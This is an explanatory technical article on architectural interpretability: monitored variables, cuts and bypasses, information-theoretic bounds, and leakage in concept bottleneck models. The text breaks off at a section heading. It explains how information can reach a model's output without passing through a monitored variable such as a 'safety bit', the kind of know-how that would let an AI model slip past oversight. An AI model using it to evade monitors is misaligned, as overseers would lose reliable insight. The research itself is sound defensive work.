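# Building interpretability into model architecture with bottlenecks that generation must pass through

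## What it means for an output to depend on a monitored variable

Neural networks learn from data, and their designers do not decide what most of the numbers inside them stand for. People who want to know why a network gave a certain answer therefore tend to study it after training, which is called post-hoc analysis. Another approach is to design the network from the start to compute a quantity with a human meaning, such as a bit that marks a request as safe or a list of named properties of a bird, and to make the output depend on it. A monitored variable is a quantity of this kind, which people can read and which should influence the output.

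Shani (2026), in *From Found to Designed*, draws the contrast in terms of concepts, meaning human-understandable properties such as "legal text" or "striped wing". Language models already contain much concept-like structure, but researchers find it after training, and what they find is not very stable. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to break a trained model's internal numbers into separate features. Shani cites comparisons in which only a fraction of these features reappear when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start. A variable that the architecture defines at least has a fixed location. In *Safe Transformer* (2026), Feng, Gambardella and colleagues place a single "safety bit" between the layers of a language model. The bit is 1 for a helpful answer and 0 for a refusal, and an operator can read or overwrite it.

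The variable should be readable and overwritable, and the generator, meaning whatever part of the network produces the output, should be unable to work without it. This last requirement is much harder to meet, because information in a modern network has many routes from input to output.

### Routes through a language model

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The vector that the network holds for a token at a given layer is its hidden state. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the hidden state at layer ℓ as a running sum:

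h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k), for k = 1 to ℓ

Here h_0 is the token's starting vector. Attn_k is what the attention module of layer k adds, mostly information from other tokens, and MLP_k is what a small network that processes each token separately adds. Every module takes the sum so far as input and adds to it. After the last layer, an output head converts the hidden state into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a further step turns them into probabilities. The model then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

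Adding a monitored variable to the sum leaves other paths to the output open by default. If the variable enters at layer 12, the sum already contains the starting vector and the contributions of eleven layers, and all of that continues towards the output unless a later module cancels it.

Training does nothing to stop information from bypassing the monitored variable. A language model learns by lowering a loss, usually the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. This loss depends only on the predictions, so two networks that predict equally well have the same loss, even if one routes its information through the monitored variable and the other does not.

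A model's hidden states can carry far more information than its answer needs. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed images to three vision-language models and asked for a one-word reply on whether a certain object was present. The reply carries one bit, but simple linear classifiers recovered nearly everything about the scene from the hidden states, including the colours and materials of objects that the question never mentioned, though the target's position was harder to recover. The two logits for "yes" and "no" contained mainly what could change the answer, such as noise in the image. As the experimenters included more of the top logits, they recovered more of the detail that the question hadn't asked about, so the information is only partly narrowed even at the end of the network.

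### Measuring information in bits

Information theory can measure how much information bypasses the monitored variable. The entropy of a quantity X is H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x)), which Bédard (2025) derives in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* as the smallest average number of bits needed to communicate the value of X. If X has n equally likely values, its entropy is log₂ n. Mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), is how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. It is zero exactly when X and Y are independent.

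Mutual information also has a conditional form, I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z). If X is the input, Y the output and Z the monitored variable, this is a natural measure of unmonitored information, because it is how much more someone who has already read Z can learn about the input from the output.

### Three ways to attach a variable

We can draw a network's computation as a diagram with an arrow from each quantity to whatever the network computes from it. A monitored variable can fit into this diagram in three ways.

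In a readout, the input determines a hidden state H, H determines the output, and a side arrow runs from H to Z, with no arrow leaving Z. The usual example is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from hidden states. Tong and Yu (2026), in *Bypass Observation*, propose a very pure readout, a separate read-only head whose results never re-enter the model's computation. (Their "bypass" is the head itself. In discussions of bottlenecks the word more often means a path by which information reaches the output without going through the monitored variable, and it has that meaning from here on.) Deleting a readout leaves every output unchanged. Fedzechkina and colleagues stress that a probe's accuracy measures whether information is available in a hidden state, not whether the model uses it. The same is true of readouts written in prose. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language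 Autoencoders* (2026) considers written explanations of a single hidden state, and observes that the hidden state limits what its explanation can convey but not what the model's later computation depends on.

In a side input, the input influences Z and Z influences the output, but the input also influences the output through a bypass R. Written reasoning has this structure. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) models the final answer as a function of both the prompt and the reasoning text, so the prompt can affect the answer directly as well as through the reasoning. Many image classifiers with named concepts also have this structure. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) shows that a family of them consists of the same three parts: a network that predicts concepts,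 a network that computes an extra unlabelled vector, and a predictor that takes both.

When the monitored variable is a side input, the generator can learn to ignore it. This happened in early text models with a latent variable meant to summarise the sentence. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) describes this failure, called posterior collapse, which leaves the generator as a plain language model. Better optimisation may not prevent it, because if the generator is flexible enough to fit the text from the preceding words alone, the training objective is at its best when the latent variable carries no information. *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models* (2026) makes the related point that a good fit to the data does not establish what role the latent variable plays.

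*The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) describes a version of the problem in models that combine an interpretable part with an open path. The open path quickly fits the target, and the interpretable part stops learning. The paper proposes giving the open path the interpretable part's predictions while blocking the training signal that would flow back, so that the interpretable part learns just as it would alone. This protects the variable during training but does not restrict how much the open path carries afterward.

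The monitored variable Z is a cut when every path from the input X to the output Y passes through it, as in X → Z → Y. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) starts from a pipeline of this kind, from image to internal representation to concepts to label, and adds a training penalty on the information that the concepts retain about the image. A bottleneck is a point in the computation that limits what can pass on to the output, and a cut makes a bottleneck strict if the variable at the cut is small.

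A cut is harder to build in a transformer than to draw in a diagram, because attention in the upper layers reads from other token positions. Those positions need the same restriction, as does any other access the upper layers have to the prompt. Many designs also include an unlabelled channel in the bottleneck, made up of variables that were not assigned a meaning in training. Every path still crosses the bottleneck, but some paths go through the unlabelled channel and bypass the part that people can read.

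### What a cut and a bypass let through

The difference between a cut and a side input shows up in two inequalities. Both come from the chain rule that Bédard uses to prove the data processing inequality, which is the theorem that processing cannot create information about the original. What Y and Z jointly reveal about X splits in two ways:

I(X;Y,Z) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z) = I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y)

With a cut at Z, the output has no source of information about the input apart from Z, so I(X;Y|Z) = 0. The term I(X;Z|Y) cannot be negative. Hence

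I(X;Y) ≤ I(X;Z) ≤ H(Z).

The output cannot contain more information about the input than the monitored variable does, and that information cannot exceed the variable's entropy. If the variable is a single bit, the output can contain at most one bit of information about the input.

Now open a bypass R, and suppose that the output depends on the input only through Z and R. Hold Z fixed at some value. Whatever in the output still varies with the input must have arrived through R, so for that value of Z the diagram is a chain X → R → Y, and the same theorem applies to it. Averaging over the values of Z gives

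I(X;Y|Z) ≤ I(X;R|Z).

The unmonitored part of the output can contain no more information about the input than the bypass, R, carries beyond Z. This bound is useful if R is narrow. If R is the full hidden state of an ordinary transformer, the bound can be as large as H(X|Z), all the information about the input that Z doesn't capture, and it then places no restriction on the output.

A simple example has eight equally likely prompts, so H(X) = 3 bits, and each prompt needs a different answer. The monitored variable is one bit, equal to 0 for four prompts and 1 for the other four. With a cut, the generator receives only this bit. It can give at most one correct answer for each value of the bit, so it is right on at most two of the eight prompts. If it spreads its probability evenly over the four answers that fit the bit, its loss is 2 bits per prompt, compared with 0 for a generator that receives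 the whole prompt. An uneven split increases the loss, to about 2.46 bits per prompt if the bit singles out one prompt of the eight, because the bit's entropy is then only about 0.54 bits.

Adding a bypass that identifies the prompt within its group of four, which takes 2 bits, makes every answer correct. The output now reflects all 3 bits of the input, but the monitored variable carries only one of them. The 2 bits that restored the quality pass through the bypass unmonitored. This is the basic trade-off between transparency and quality, and a designer can reduce it only by making the monitored variable carry more of the information the task needs.

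The cut inequality limits information about the input, not the amount of knowledge stored in the generator's weights. If the weights already contain both a poem and a thousand-word recipe for something dangerous, one bit is enough to choose between them. The limit also grows with the length of the output. A network that passes one new bit through the cut for each token can pass up to 500 bits over a 500-token reply, and whoever monitors it has to interpret the whole sequence.

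### Four questions for every design

Statistics from normal operation cannot always show whether the output uses the monitored variable. In the eight-prompt example, suppose we widen the bypass from 2 bits to 3, so that it identifies the prompt completely, and the generator takes its answer from the bypass alone. The answers are all still correct, the monitored bit still matches them as well as before, and I(X;Y|Z) is still 2 bits. A record of prompts, monitored bits and answers therefore cannot distinguish this network from the one that needed the bit.

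Setting the variable by hand and observing how the output changes, which is called an intervention, does distinguish the two networks. Flipping the bit changes the answer in the network with the 2-bit bypass but not in the one with the 3-bit bypass. The general reason, which *Directed Information* (2026) takes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is that statistical dependence need not correspond to a causal effect. A measure due to Ay and Polani, set out in *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020), expresses the causal effect in bits by randomising one variable while holding others at fixed values. Randomising the monitored bit while holding the bypass fixed gives 1 bit for the network with the 2-bit bypass and 0 for the one with the 3-bit bypass.

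The choice of intervention also matters. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which two internal nodes, A and B, each copy a binary input, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. Forcing A to 0 never changes the output, because B still copies the input. Forcing A to 1 makes the output 1 even when the input is 0. An investigator who only switched components off would wrongly conclude that A does nothing.

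An output can depend entirely on a variable called "safe" that has little to do with safety. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that training a variable to predict its concept does not stop it from encoding other things, in the worst case the entire input. Suppose the "bit" in the eight-prompt example is really a decimal number between 0 and 1. A network could use 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 for the four unsafe prompts and 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 for the safe ones. Anyone who rounds the number reads the right label and the cut is intact, but all 3 bits get through. Information that a concept variable carries beyond its label is called leakage. Almudévar and colleagues express the absence of leakage as I(Z;X|C) = 0, which means that once the concept's true value C is known, the variable Z reveals nothing more about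 the input X.

An output can use the monitored variable and still get most of its content from the bypass. Debot and Marra measure reliance on the bypass by replacing its contents with a value unrelated to the input and counting how often the prediction stays the same. In the eight-prompt example with the 2-bit bypass, freezing the bypass at one value preserves two of the eight answers, a score of 25%, even though flipping the monitored bit changes every answer. Debot and Marra therefore treat heavy use of concepts as a weaker requirement than low reliance on the bypass.

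They also describe a case where an information measure alone would mislead. The correct answer is 1 when exactly one of two binary concepts is 1, and the final predictor is linear. The concepts determine the answer completely, so I(X;Y|Z) is zero once the predictions are right. But no linear function of the two concepts can compute that answer, so the network computes it elsewhere and sends the result through the bypass. The final predictor therefore gets the answer from the bypass, even though the bypass adds no information in the technical sense.

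Designs that score each variable's contribution to an output, known as attribution, can be checked more directly. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) requires the scored variables to be part of the computation that produces the output, which excludes readouts. The scores must also predict in advance how much an intervention will move a logit, and the gap between the predicted and observed change must stay below a stated tolerance. This is a demanding standard for the accuracy of the scores, but a variable with a small share of the output can still meet it, even one whose score is correctly close to zero.

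Making the output depend on a monitored variable can lower accuracy. In the eight-prompt example, the cut eliminated three quarters of the correct answers. Real concepts usually capture more of the task than that, but where they do not determine the answer, as Almudévar and colleagues note, removing everything else from the representation has to lower accuracy. The variable also requires labelled concepts and extra training, and it sometimes slows generation. The fair comparison is with a similar network, trained on the same data, that lacks the monitored variable. If the two networks perform equally well, either the variable carries everything the task needs or information is bypassing the variable.

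## Concept bottleneck classifiers and the information that leaks through them

In 2009, some systems for recognising faces and animals predicted named properties first and then used them to predict the answer, but networks that learned to go directly from pixels to the answer soon became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) revived the idea for deep networks. In its model, a concept predictor g turns the input x, such as a photograph, into a list of concept values ĉ = g(x), and a label predictor f turns that list into the output, such as a species of bird. Since f never receives the photograph, the concept layer is a cut, meaning that all information from the input to the output must pass through it.

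Building such a model takes little engineering. Koh and colleagues take an ordinary network, resize one layer so that it has one neuron per concept, and add a loss that trains each neuron to predict its concept. Most of the effort goes into the data, because people have to label every training example with its concepts c as well as its answer y.

### Three ways to train the two parts

Training involves two losses. The concept loss L_C measures how far the predicted concepts are from the true ones, and the task loss L_Y measures how far the final prediction is from the true label. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using them.

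Independent training fits the two parts separately. The label predictor learns from the true concepts, the concept predictor learns to reproduce them from the input, and the two parts meet only at test time, when f receives predicted concepts instead of true ones. (Steerling-8B, a language model with a concept layer, also uses true concept labels in training.) Sequential training fits the concept predictor first, in the same way, and then trains f on its predictions, which lets f adapt to the errors that g typically makes. Joint training fits both parts at once by minimising, over all training examples,

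L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c)

The weight λ balances the two losses. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary classifier with a narrow layer, and as λ becomes very large, training approaches sequential training. The task loss affects the concept values only in joint training, so only joint training can adjust the "striped wing" neuron to help name the species.

Koh and colleagues tested the three on two tasks. One was to grade the severity of arthritis in 36,369 knee X-rays from 0 to 3, using ten concepts that radiologists also use, such as bone spurs and joint space narrowing. The other was to classify 11,788 photographs of birds into 200 species, using 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. They measured error on the X-ray task as root mean square error, in grades.

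| Training | Knee X-rays, error in grades | Birds, error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard network, no concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

On the X-rays, predicting through the concepts did not increase error, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the standard network. Radiologists use these concepts to assign the grade, so the list contains most of what the task needs. On the birds, independent training added 6.5 percentage points of error relative to the standard network, and joint training added 2.4. The joint model had the same concept list and architecture as the other two, and its concept error was nearly the same (3.1% against 3.4%). Koh and colleagues attribute its advantage to its freedom to modify the concepts in ways that help the task, which implies that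 its concept values carried information besides the concepts.

The bottleneck kept out some unwanted information. In a variant of the bird task, Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own type of background during training, then reassigned the backgrounds for the test. The standard network's error rose to 62.7%, compared with 48.2% for the joint and independent models. Several species share each concept, so a concept appears against many backgrounds and doesn't predict any one of them well. The bottleneck models' error was still about twice the original rate, so the background was influencing the concept values too.

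### Correcting concepts at test time

A person who notices a mistake in the predicted concepts can correct the value and rerun the label predictor. Koh and colleagues simulated this by copying in the true values from the dataset. On the X-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error from over 0.4 grades to about 0.3. On the birds, they corrected related attributes together, such as all those for wing colour, and had to correct several groups to get a large gain. The bird results are optimistic, as Koh and colleagues acknowledge, because they had cleaned up noisy attribute labels by giving every bird of a species the same ones. Each correction therefore supplied a fact about the species and never a mistaken observation of the individual bird.

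Independently trained models benefited most from corrections, because their label predictors had learned from the true concepts that corrections supply. But in a joint model with a small λ, the concept values had drifted away from the true concepts, and replacing all of them with the true ones slightly increased the model's error on the X-rays.

How well corrections work also depends on whether the label predictor receives concepts as raw scores or as probabilities. The sequential and joint bird models use raw scores, which have no natural value for "definitely present", so Koh and colleagues set a corrected score to the 95th percentile of the scores seen in training, or to the 5th for "absent". When they gave the joint model's label predictor probabilities instead, corrections worked better, but the error before any correction rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. They suspected that probabilities made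 training harder. Raw scores can also carry more information that the concept labels don't describe.

### How a probability carries more than its label

Suppose four species of bird are equally common and the only concept is "striped wing". Stripes appear on 97% of species A, 83% of B, 17% of C and 3% of D. When a photograph is too blurred to show the stripes, the concept predictor does best by judging the species from the bird's general look and outputting that species' percentage. A person who reads 0.83 concludes that the bird probably has stripes, but the label predictor can use the same number to identify species B, because no other species produces it.

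The species has an entropy of 2 bits. Knowing whether a bird really has stripes provides 0.57 bits, and the best guess based on that knowledge is right 48.5% of the time. The model's predicted probability of stripes provides all 2 bits, so a guess based on it is always right. Each probability in this example is perfectly calibrated, so the leak is not due to a training failure. A model can leak a lot of information even when it reports its concepts as accurately as the photographs allow.

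Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Leakage is the information that the model's concept values ĉ provide about the label once the true concepts c are known. In the example, it is 2 − 0.57 = 1.43 bits. This definition includes only information about the label, so leakage can never exceed the broader measure I(ĉ; x | c).

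In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) constructed a case in which the concepts should have been useless. They removed every 4 and 5 from a standard dataset of handwritten digits and kept equal numbers of odd and even digits. The model had to predict whether a digit was odd or even using only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both are false for every remaining image, so a label predictor that relied on their meaning would be right half the time. Training was sequential, so the concept predictor learned without any signal from the task. The label predictor was still right on 69% of the test images.

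With two equally likely answers, 69% accuracy requires at least 0.11 bits of information about the label. The true concepts never vary, so all of this information is leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues argue that it leaks because the probability of "is a 4" depends on an image's distance from the network's decision boundary for 4s, which changes with the shape of the digit. In their data, the "is a 4" output had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction in which the images vary, and that direction alone predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 86% accuracy.

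In *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022) repeated the test with a simpler label predictor, which copies the answer of the most similar training examples. It was right 67.3% of the time when it received probabilities and 50.5% when it received them rounded to 0 or 1. Rounding removed the leak here because the probabilities of both concepts round to 0 for every digit.

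Meaningless concepts also leak information. Mahinpei and colleagues defined concepts by random cuts through the space of images and found that the probabilities of these concepts captured much of how the images vary, and that leakage increased with the number of concepts. Even after rounding, a modest number of random concepts carried more information about the images than one might expect. This last result is not leakage under the conditional definition, because the true values of those concepts contain the same information, but it shows that a long list of binary concepts can carry a lot of information. The bird model's 112 attributes can carry up to 112 bits, while naming one of 200 species takes fewer than 8.

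### Missing concepts, and leakage between concepts

Leakage gets worse when the concept list omits something the task needs. Mahinpei and colleagues generated data with three independent yes-or-no concepts and a label that is positive when at least two of them are true. They then trained a joint model on only two of the concepts. Those two determine the label only when they agree, which is half the time; otherwise the label depends on the third concept. A classifier given the true values of the two known concepts therefore scored 0.875 on AUC, the chance that a random positive example ranks above a random negative one. The joint model scored 0.999. Each of its two concept variables also encoded information about the missing concept and predicted it with an AUC of about 0.75.

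Mahinpei and colleagues tried to prevent leakage by adding an unlabeled variable, which they hoped would represent the missing concept and keep information about it out of the other two variables. But the added variable did not align consistently with the missing concept across training runs, and it sometimes carried information about the known concepts. Forcing the variables to be uncorrelated also failed, because uncorrelated variables can still share a great deal of information.

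Two kinds of leakage occur together in this experiment. In the notation of *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026), task leakage means that a concept's variable contains more information about the label than the true concept does, or I(Ĉᵢ;Y) > I(Cᵢ;Y). Leakage between concepts means that the variable for one concept contains more information about another than the two true concepts share, or I(Ĉᵢ;Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ;Cⱼ). If the "red wing" variable also encodes the shape of the beak, correcting the wing colour will overwrite what the model had recorded about the beak. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) therefore holds that leakage between concepts is always undesirable, whereas task leakage can be useful when it is well controlled.

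### Scores and tests

Leakage can't be computed exactly for a real network, so Makonnen and colleagues estimate it. They train two classifiers to predict the label, one from the true concepts and the other from the true concepts plus the model's values for them. The estimate is how much lower the second classifier's average loss is. On synthetic data in which they controlled the leakage, the estimate generally rose and fell with it. Some estimates were negative, which is impossible for mutual information. This can happen because each classifier's average loss is only an upper bound on the entropy it approximates, so the difference between the two losses can be too high or too low.

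*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) proposes separate scores for task leakage and leakage between concepts, and *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applies both to four designs. An ordinary concept bottleneck model scored 0.052 for task leakage and 0.012 for leakage between concepts. An energy-based design, which searches for the combination of concepts and label that best fits the image, scored 0.002 and 0.000. Its scores were this low because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts, so all the information about the label bypasses the concept variables. A leakage score describes what the concept variables contain, so it is of little use without a separate check that the output depends on them.

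In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park (2026) uses two tests that work on the output instead. In the first, Park shuffles the concept labels among the training images and retrains the model. Shuffling preserves the labels' overall statistics but removes their connection to the image and its class, so a model that relies on the meaning of its concepts should do no better than chance. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, chance is 1%. A model with binary concepts scored 1.0%. A "label-free" model, whose continuous concept scores come from a network that compares images with text, scored 65.3%, about the same as with the correct labels. Because the test requires retraining, it shows how much a design can leak, which may be more than a particular trained model does.

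The second test replaces all the predicted concepts with the true ones. If the label predictor uses what the concepts mean, accuracy should rise or hold steady. The binary model's accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 62.0% to 75.1%, while the label-free model's fell sharply. On CIFAR-10, the label-free model's accuracy had already dropped from 86.7% to 77.8% after Park corrected 50 of its 143 concepts. A fall suggests leakage but could have other causes. Koh and colleagues note that a label predictor trained on predicted concepts was not trained on the distribution of true ones.

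*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) tested whether the concept predictor uses the right part of the image, which neither of the other tests checks. It applied saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect an output, to the same bird and X-ray tasks. Espinosa Zarlenga summarises the result as showing that a model can predict a concept accurately even when it relies on features that don't belong to that concept.

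### The argument that there was never a bottleneck

Almudévar and colleagues attribute leakage to the training objective. The concept loss makes a variable *sufficient* for predicting its concept, but no term makes it *minimal*, meaning free of everything else. The architecture forces information through the concept variables without limiting what they carry, and the task loss rewards any information that helps predict the label. In most real tasks, the concepts don't fully determine the label, so a model trained on both losses gains by storing extra information in its concept variables.

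Their remedy adds the missing term, a penalty with weight γ on the difference between each concept variable's actual value and the value a small function predicts from the true concept alone. For a yes-or-no concept, the predicted value is +3 or −3, so the penalty pushes the variable towards the same value for every image with a striped wing. The network also adds random noise to each variable, which masks small deviations that could still carry extra information. The penalty is an upper bound on the conditional mutual information I(Zⱼ;X|Cⱼ).

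Almudévar and colleagues measured the effect by leaving some task-relevant attributes out of the concept list and estimating what percentage of the uncertainty about them the concept variables removed. The table gives this percentage first and the task accuracy second. MPI3D and Shapes3D contain images generated from a few known factors, such as colour and shape, and AwA2 contains animal photographs.

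| Dataset | No penalty | Weak penalty | Medium penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% / 99.9% | 10.7% / 92.7% | 6.7% / 46.0% | 0.0% / 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% / 100% | 2.5% / 100% | 0.2% / 32.2% | 0.0% / 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% / 73.8% | 18.0% / 72.4% | 18.1% / 70.8% | 17.6% / 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% / 77.6% | 3.4% / 78.3% | 2.8% / 77.4% | 2.4% / 73.5% |
| AwA2 | 1.4% / 91.1% | 1.0% / 90.6% | 0.9% / 90.1% | 0.7% / 88.7% |

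Task accuracy collapsed on the first two datasets because the model has to name an object's shape from concepts that contain very little information about shape. The unpenalised model's near-perfect accuracy shows how much information was leaking. Almudévar and colleagues argue that losing this accuracy is not a defect, since the concepts never justified it. Concept accuracy hardly changed, falling by at most half a percentage point.

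On photographs the penalty did much less. It removed almost none of the measured leakage on CIFAR-10 and lowered accuracy by up to 3.3 points, and on the birds the changes in leakage are within the variation between training runs. The Shapes3D row also shows that the measure can miss leakage. With the weak penalty, the concept variables contained almost nothing about the two omitted attributes, floor and wall colour, yet the model still classified every shape correctly. The strong penalty reduced accuracy to 30.1%, so the concepts alone cannot explain the perfect score. Information about shape must still have been passing through the concept variables, and a test for floor and wall colour could not detect it.

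The penalty made corrections more dependable on CIFAR-10 and the bird dataset. Ordinary models sometimes became less accurate as Almudévar and colleagues corrected more concepts, while models with a weak or medium penalty improved the most. On AwA2, where little information leaked to begin with, all designs responded about equally well to corrections.

### The defence of leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that these models leak but does not think the leakage should be eliminated, because concept lists are almost always incomplete. Labelling is expensive, and nobody can foresee every property that a task will need. The input therefore contains information about the label that even perfect concepts would miss (I(Y;X|C) > 0). A model that passes on only the concepts must lose this information, and Espinosa Zarlenga assumes that people will not accept a large loss of accuracy in return for transparency.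 Some critics call leaky models uninterpretable, but Espinosa Zarlenga argues that because the field has no agreed measure of interpretability, critics should judge models by what they can measure, such as task accuracy, concept accuracy and the response to corrections.

On this view, designers should therefore control leakage instead of eliminating it. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign when it meets two conditions. The first, sufficiency, requires that R, the part of the representation that corrections leave alone, contains everything about the label that the concepts miss, so that I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C). Almudévar and colleagues use the term in a different sense. The second, localisation, requires that the information about each concept sits in the part that a correction overwrites. To encourage both, training adds another task loss, calculated with every concept set to its true value.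 Independent training is the extreme case, in which only this loss trains the label predictor.

Espinosa Zarlenga tested the proposal on the birds with only 22 concepts. One model had 22 concept variables and an unlabelled channel of 500 more, and was trained with the additional loss. The other was trained independently and had only the 22 concepts. The leaky model identified 73.3% of the birds, and the independent model identified 47.6%. They predicted the concepts about equally well, and the leaky model also responded better to corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five inputs with the most weight in each model's decision about each species. On average, the two models' lists had 4.3 entries in common, nearly as many as the 4.5 shared by two independently trained models that differed only in their random start. Without the additional loss, the overlap was 2.0.

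These results show that a leaky model can respond well to corrections. They are weaker evidence about how much of the output depends on the concepts, because a list of the five inputs with the largest weights leaves out the combined effect of the other 517. The gap of nearly 26 points between the two models suggests that this effect is large. Freezing the unlabelled channel and counting how many answers stay the same, as Debot and Marra do, would measure it directly.

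Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that when the list of concepts is incomplete, models that don't leak cannot fully explain their predictions either. But if the output depends only on the concepts, they do explain the model's prediction, even though they may not explain why a bird belongs to its species. Someone who wants the most accurate classifier that accepts corrections has good reason to prefer the leaky model, but someone who needs to know that nothing unmonitored influenced the output does not.

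Espinosa Zarlenga had warned that localisation and sufficiency could not guarantee that a model responds well to concept corrections, since its response also depends on the label predictor. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), which Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote, proves that correcting concepts can increase the error by any amount, even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds arbitrarily closely.

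Correcting a concept can make a correct label wrong. Suppose that a yes-or-no concept is predicted wrongly for one image in ten, and that the unlabelled channel carries one bit, which is 1 when the right answer differs from the predicted concept and 0 when they match. The label predictor combines the two and is always right. If someone corrects a mistaken concept but leaves the channel at 1, the label predictor still reverses the concept and gives the wrong answer.

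In practice people correct a few concepts and leave the rest, so Verghese and colleagues also examined models with only some concepts corrected. They trained models on 80 different lists of 50 bird concepts each and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's additional loss term, correcting all 50 concepts helped slightly on average, but in 91.2% of the orders the model's loss at some point rose above its level before any correction. Most of these setbacks were small. A further loss term, which penalises the model whenever correcting one more concept makes its answer worse, lowered the share to 51.4% and the average size of the worst setback by more than 90%, while accuracy stayed at about 78%. The harm was greater for concept lists that left more of the task unexplained.

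### Binary concepts and concept embeddings

Designers who want to restrict what a concept can carry often pass only a 0 or a 1 to the label predictor. Each concept then carries at most one bit. Leakage can still occur when the concept predictor's mistakes follow a pattern that depends on the label, but it has far less room. Park's comparison puts the cost of binary concepts relative to probabilities at 0.3 points of accuracy on the birds, 0.8 on CIFAR-10 and 1.3 on CIFAR-100. (Park's binary models average their answer over many lists of 0s and 1s drawn from the probabilities, so the probabilities still affect the output, though only through the mix of lists.)

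Modelling how concepts occur together can recover much of what binary concepts lose. Park's own design assigns each image to a mixture of typical combinations, such as "black wings and a black body", so that correcting one concept also updates the others. It identified 72.4% of the birds, against 67.5% for the ordinary model with probabilities. After five corrections, Park's design identified 96.9%.

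Rounding also discards uncertainty about the concept. Lockhart and colleagues made a dataset in which the concept is impossible to judge for one of the two classes and easy for the other, so uncertainty about the concept indicates the class. Rounded concepts gave 51.9% accuracy. They then ran the concept predictor repeatedly while switching off random neurons, rounded each result and averaged them. This raised accuracy to 95.2%, while accuracy in the odd-or-even test stayed at chance. They regard the method as a way to express uncertainty without leakage. Under the conditional definition the improvement is still leakage, because the true concept contains none of this information, but a person can identify what leaked as uncertainty about the concept.

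Another compromise is to confine leakage to known places. Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, use a decision tree, a flow chart of yes-or-no questions, as the label predictor. They first train it on true binary concepts. Where the tree can't divide the examples any further, they let it use the probabilities of concepts that already appear on that branch. Any question added this way must use information that the true values lack, so each leak appears as an extra question on a particular branch, and the entropy that the question removes measures the leak's size.

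Concept embeddings go in the opposite direction and give each concept more room. For concept j the network computes two vectors from the image, e⁺ for "present" and e⁻ for "absent", along with a probability p, and passes the label predictor the mixture

eⱼ = pⱼ eⱼ⁺ + (1 − pⱼ) eⱼ⁻

A correction sets p to 1 or 0, which selects one of the two vectors. Both vectors come from the image, and nothing restricts what they contain. With 16 numbers per vector, as in Park's experiments, the bird model passes on 1,792 numbers for its 112 concepts. People can read the probabilities, but the vectors can carry other information about the image. So even if someone sets every probability by hand, the output can still change with the photograph.

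In Almudévar and colleagues' tests on MPI3D, concept embeddings retained more information about the omitted attribute than a network with no concepts did (43.2% against 35.0%). In Park's comparison, embeddings identified 69.6% of the birds before any correction, 2.3 points more than binary concepts. But averaged over the whole process of correcting concepts one by one, accuracy was 87.5% for embeddings and 96.0% for binary concepts. Park had trained the embeddings without simulated corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga finds that when training includes random corrections, as in the original design, embedding models respond to corrections about as well as models with very little leakage, or better.

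## Image and protein generators with a concept layer

A classifier needs only enough information to choose a label, but an image generator has to determine every pixel. Eight yes-or-no concepts, such as "smiling" and "wavy hair", distinguish at most 2⁸ = 256 kinds of face. No list people could write would also specify the shape of the ears, the lighting and the background. A generator that received only the concepts would have to draw the same face whenever it received the same combination. Image generators therefore also need an unlabelled channel for everything the list omits.

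Most of the information in a generator's output therefore has to bypass the concepts. A designer can still impose the weaker requirement that information about a *named* concept reach the output only through that concept's variable. If the unlabelled channel also records that a face is smiling, the generator can get the smile from there, and setting "smiling" to 0 may change nothing. The requirement is I(U;C) = 0, where I is mutual information, U is the unlabelled channel and C is the true concept.

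### How the concept layer works

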